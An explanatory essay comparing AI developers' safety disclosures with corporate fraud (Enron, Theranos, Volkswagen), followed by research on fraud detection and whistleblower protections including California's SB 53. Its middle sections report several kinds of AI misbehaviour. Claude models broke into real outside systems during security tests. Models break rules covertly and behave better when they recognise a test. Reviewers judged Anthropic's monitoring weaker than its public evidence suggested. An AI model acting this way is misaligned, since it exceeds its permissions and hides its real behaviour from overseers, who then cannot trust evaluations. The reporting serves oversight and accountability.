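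Landymore (2026), in *The Parallels Between Nvidia and Enron Are Starting to Get Downright Bizarre*, reported separate doubts about how much of Nvidia's revenue came from illegal sales to Chinese companies and whether Nvidia had covered up those sales. A cover-up would be a serious deception, but it would be about who bought the chips. Landymore wrote that the conduct was very different from Enron's and that Nvidia was plainly making a great deal of money.

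Gene Marks, an accountant, advises sceptics of AI financing to "Read the footnotes. Argue about consolidation", but not to call these companies Enron. His advice is fair on the present evidence, but footnotes give totals without showing whether managers expect to renew a lease, and private AI developers and data-centre operators don't have to publish accounts at all. Outsiders therefore can't trace how much of the spending comes from people paying to use AI and how much from investors' money circulating among these companies. Footnotes also wouldn't have revealed Enron's unwritten promises to its partners.

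### Whether a developer could hide a safety problem

A customer can find out in a minute whether a model writes working software. It is much harder to find out whether the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, or whether the developer's monitoring would catch a harmful action. Such an action might occur once in millions of tasks, and the records are on the developer's computers.

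A developer could therefore hide a safety shortfall more easily than it could hide a weak model. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban can be enforced only if someone discovers that a statement is false or misleading.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"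 and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since details of monitoring failures could help someone evade the monitoring. But a careful reader of the public version would have come away with too favourable an impression of it.

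A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more non-public information than the first. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about AI speeding up AI research.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

The value of such reviews depends on who controls the evidence and the final text. The terms changed considerably during 2026.

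| Arrangement | What the assessors see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | The internal report and extensive other private data | Redact any non-public information; METR may say whether this affected its findings |
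| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Redact narrow categories agreed in advance, with no veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything because some information would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic has given six METR staff company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and compares them with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI described the terms for its own assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

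SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal powers and is inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside, and that METR has too few people for the job.

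Despite these weaknesses, having outsiders inside the company is better than having none. Andersen was a much larger firm with legal duties, and it approved Enron's accounts anyway while earning large fees from the company. Anthropic's stated rule is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and METR has already published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked.

### What the companies have disclosed, and why Robinson left

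The developers have reported some of their own embarrassing failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, and announced them in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

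A company intent on concealment would be unlikely to have published this. But the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and was discovered partly because outsiders were about to look. A company can fail to disclose a problem because it has not found it. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). When he resigned in October 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures".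 He also argued that the failures were growing with the models' abilities. His evidence included a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants.

OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson also said his former colleagues "try to make good choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His complaint is about haste, unlike those of Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung about Theranos, where staff deleted readings and sent in another machine's results. A company can report its safety precautions honestly even when they are too weak.

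### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an oddly convenient chance to misbehave or a fictional company with hardly any files. A model that has learned what testers want may behave better when it detects these clues.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate at which it did so in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

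These invented figures show how misleading a test can become. A model faces 1,000 test scenarios, recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 200 it misbehaves 10 times, or 5% of the time. The developer reports a rate of 1%, but the rate is 5% in real work, where the model sees no sign of a test. The next model recognises 980 scenarios and misbehaves once in the remaining 20. Its reported rate is 0.1%, which makes it look ten times safer, but its rate in real work is still 5%.

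In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to tell how much they had improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

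Even if developers are honest, this can mislead everyone, including them. It also limits what an independent assessor can learn from more tests, just as extra laboratory checks did not catch Volkswagen. Records of real use are closer to the road test that caught the company, and METR's access inside Anthropic could help it study such records. But there are so many records that other AI models have to do most of the reading.

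Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as simulated. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but it did have internet access. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

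## Who uncovers corporate fraud, and how much is never found

Every fraud described so far came to light, so these cases can't show how many others stay hidden. They may also misrepresent who usually finds fraud, because a short seller rolling an SUV down a hill makes a better story than an auditor refusing to sign. Larger samples help with both problems.

### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studies 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. The cases come from 2,171 class actions that shareholders filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. The paper excludes suits that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, since weak suits tend to end that way. The frauds are described here as alleged because hardly any of the companies admitted wrongdoing.

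The researchers gathered about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first prompted its exposure. They credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal in the Enron case because it had questioned energy companies' accounts almost a year before Sherron Watkins wrote to Kenneth Lay. In 64 cases the company revealed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) lists who exposed the other 152.

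| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 15% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Customers or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC have a duty to look for false accounts, yet together they exposed fewer than one in five of these frauds. Employees can come across fraud in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to search thousands of companies for it. Journalists matter more in the biggest cases. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, journalists' share rose to 24% and auditors' fell to 7%.

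Some of these shares are uncertain. Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company's stock had risen unusually in the three months before the exposure. Employees may deserve more credit, because some probably tipped off a journalist in secret. Readers of the first Theranos article, for example, would not have known how much it owed to Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung.

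In October 2002, after the Enron scandal, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of the frauds uncovered rose from 6% to 24%.

### How long frauds last

Investigators of everyday fraud also depend heavily on insiders. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of them, and internal audits, the next most common method, exposed 15%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

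The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds involving false accounts lasted 24 months and caused a median loss of $1 million, ten times the figure for theft and misuse of a company's assets. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report typically caught frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The hotline may not explain the whole difference, since a company that sets one up probably takes other precautions too.

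These figures are only a rough guide to companies like Theranos. ACFE's members chose which cases to submit, and 90% of the cases involved somebody stealing or misusing the employer's assets, which is a kind of fraud employers usually want to catch. Among people who reported without using a formal channel, about a third went first to their direct supervisor. That is sensible if a colleague is forging invoices, but much less useful if the chief executive is responsible for the deception.

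### What Andersen's former clients revealed

The three economists later used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron, its clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers had good reason to look for fraud at these companies. No company could have foreseen this when it began a fraud. The collapse therefore served as a natural experiment, with similar companies that had used other auditors as the comparison group.

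The method has four steps:

1. Count the frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.
2. Compare how common they were among 353 former Andersen clients and among 2,404 companies with other auditors.
3. Assume that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients.
4. Divide the second group's rate by the first group's. The result is the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny finds.

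Suppose investigators find 30 frauds among 1,000 former Andersen clients and 10 among 1,000 other companies. If the other companies also had 30 frauds, ordinary scrutiny found one in three of them.

The real ratio depended on what the researchers counted as fraud. It was 29% for securities frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for restatements that corrected more than clerical errors, 47% for shareholder suits and 52% for the SEC's accounting cases. The researchers' best estimate, which combines the first two, is 33%, with a margin of error that puts it between 24% and 45%.

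In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing fraud that later led to a substantial shareholder suit. If those were a third of all the large companies committing fraud, the true figure was about 10%. The same calculation suggests that 41% of large companies misstated their accounts in a typical year, though many of those errors may have been minor or honest.

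The 10% estimate mixes two measures of fraud, because its one-third detection rate comes from accounting problems while its 3.4% comes from shareholder suits. Using the 47% detection rate for suits instead lowers the estimate to about 7%. The researchers preferred one-third because some suits concern misconduct such as secret price-fixing, which a new auditor would be unlikely to notice even at a former Andersen client.

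### Whether the assumptions hold

Andersen's clients do not appear to have been more dishonest than other companies to begin with, despite what Andersen approved at Enron. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, they looked no worse than the others. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of detected fraud.

The other assumption, that investigators found every fraud at Andersen's former clients, is almost certainly false. About a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm and had little reason to look for old mistakes. The false assumption makes the estimate of fraud too low. If Andersen's clients in the example really had 40 frauds, of which investigators found 30, then the other group also had 40, and ordinary scrutiny found only a quarter of them.

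False alarms would move the estimate in the opposite direction. A new auditor afraid of missing another Enron might demand corrections that nobody would normally require, and lawyers might sue more readily when Andersen's name was on the accounts. If 6 of the 30 cases counted as fraud in the example were false alarms and all 10 in the other group were real, ordinary scrutiny found 10 out of 24 frauds, or 42%.

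The samples were also small, with only 21 frauds exposed by auditors and 63 that led to shareholder suits across both groups. The estimate covers large listed companies around the time of the dot-com boom and bust, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since changed their audits. It is good evidence that a lot of fraud went undetected then, but weak evidence that one large company in ten is committing fraud today.

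### What happens when start-ups go public

Nobody has a comparable estimate for private companies, but going public has a similar effect to Andersen's collapse because it suddenly exposes a start-up to analysts, short sellers and class actions. A fraud that emerges soon afterwards probably began while the company was private.

In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck and colleagues used this to compare newly listed companies with and without venture capital backing. Between 2002 and 2023, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced a class action over conduct that began within two years of listing, compared with 3.4% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for industry, size and earlier growth, venture-backed companies were still 54% more likely to face one. Volatile share prices could explain part of the remaining gap, since lawyers often sue after a sharp fall, whatever caused it.

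Among American start-ups founded since 2000 that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had been involved in a detected fraud. The share committing a detected fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain the rise, because the rate stayed flat or fell at listed companies and at private companies owned by buyout funds. If people found only a third of start-up frauds, the true share would be about 5.6%. It could be higher, since fewer people are watching start-ups.

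The researchers also found that founders allegedly gave false financial information in 70% of the SEC's cases and made false claims about products in 24%. An investor who tests only the technology would therefore miss false financial information, the more common allegation.

ECGI's *Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that when a start-up has many investors, monitoring becomes "everyone’s job and no one’s job". Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% higher likelihood of fraud.

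### What insiders risk by speaking

Employees know the most about a fraud, but they often face the worst consequences for exposing it. Of the employees identified in the 2009 study, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. More than a third of the employees who spoke up hid their identity. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

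Auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client half the time, compared with about 15% of the time when someone else exposed it. But 18% of journalists who broke such a story were promoted within a year, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs.

Two federal laws are meant to help employees who report fraud. One, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, forbids listed companies to punish staff who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who wins a case can get the job back and recover lost pay. The economists found no sign that this protection led more employees to come forward, although their data ended only two years after it took effect.

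The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a financial reward for whistleblowers. If their original information leads to a successful SEC case with penalties above $1 million, they receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. The Act also forbids retaliation, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who reports only to their employer must rely on other laws.

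This leaves employees of private companies less protected. Sarbanes-Oxley mostly does not cover them. Dodd-Frank does, because the law against securities fraud also applies to private share sales, but employees have to know to report to the SEC. At Theranos, Shultz emailed Elizabeth Holmes, and Cheung wrote to the laboratory regulator. Some states fill part of the gap. California, for example, forbids employers to punish staff for reporting suspected lawbreaking to a supervisor or the government.

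A start-up may also have too little money left to fund a reward. Holmes's SEC penalty was $500,000, which by itself would have been below the threshold for a reward.

Employees may also hesitate because they believe in the company. The University of St. Gallen's *A Fish Rots from the Head Down* describes research that followed Theranos over 15 years, using court testimony, emails and private messages. Founders often control what employees know and whom they can talk to outside the company. Founders are also the main source of the company's sense of purpose, which affects how staff interpret a practice that looks wrong.

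### Whether rewards improve detection

The best evidence in the 2009 study comes from an older law, the False Claims Act, which gives people who expose fraud against the federal government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies earn much of their income from government programmes, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

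Healthcare might differ for other reasons. Its employees may be more sensitive to wrongdoing because the industry is heavily regulated, or they may see more because they work closer to senior managers. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for both. Rewards did not seem to encourage baseless claims, since a smaller share of suits proved frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. But judging by the percentages, only about 20 of the 152 cases came from healthcare, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result considerably.

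The rewards can also be slow to arrive. Three whistleblowers in the sample waited five to ten years for rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

In February 2010 Dyck and colleagues argued for extending such rewards to frauds against shareholders, and Congress passed that change in July. The study's data end in 2004, so they can't show whether the SEC's programme has worked.

### New protection for AI developers' staff

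Most whistleblower rules would not cover an AI developer's employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap, and it also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach. It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee. A safety tester probably does, but a sales engineer who stumbles on an alarming test result may not. The law applies only to people whose employment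 contracts come under California law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee who reported monthly on its investigation and send summaries to its officers and directors quarterly. At Theranos, the directors would have learned of the problems from such summaries, though Holmes could still have outvoted them.

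Insiders may also help enforce the ban on misleading statements. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so the state may need someone who can show what managers knew.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, but an employee who thinks a developer has lied to investors about safety could still seek one from the SEC. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley also protects that employee from retaliation.
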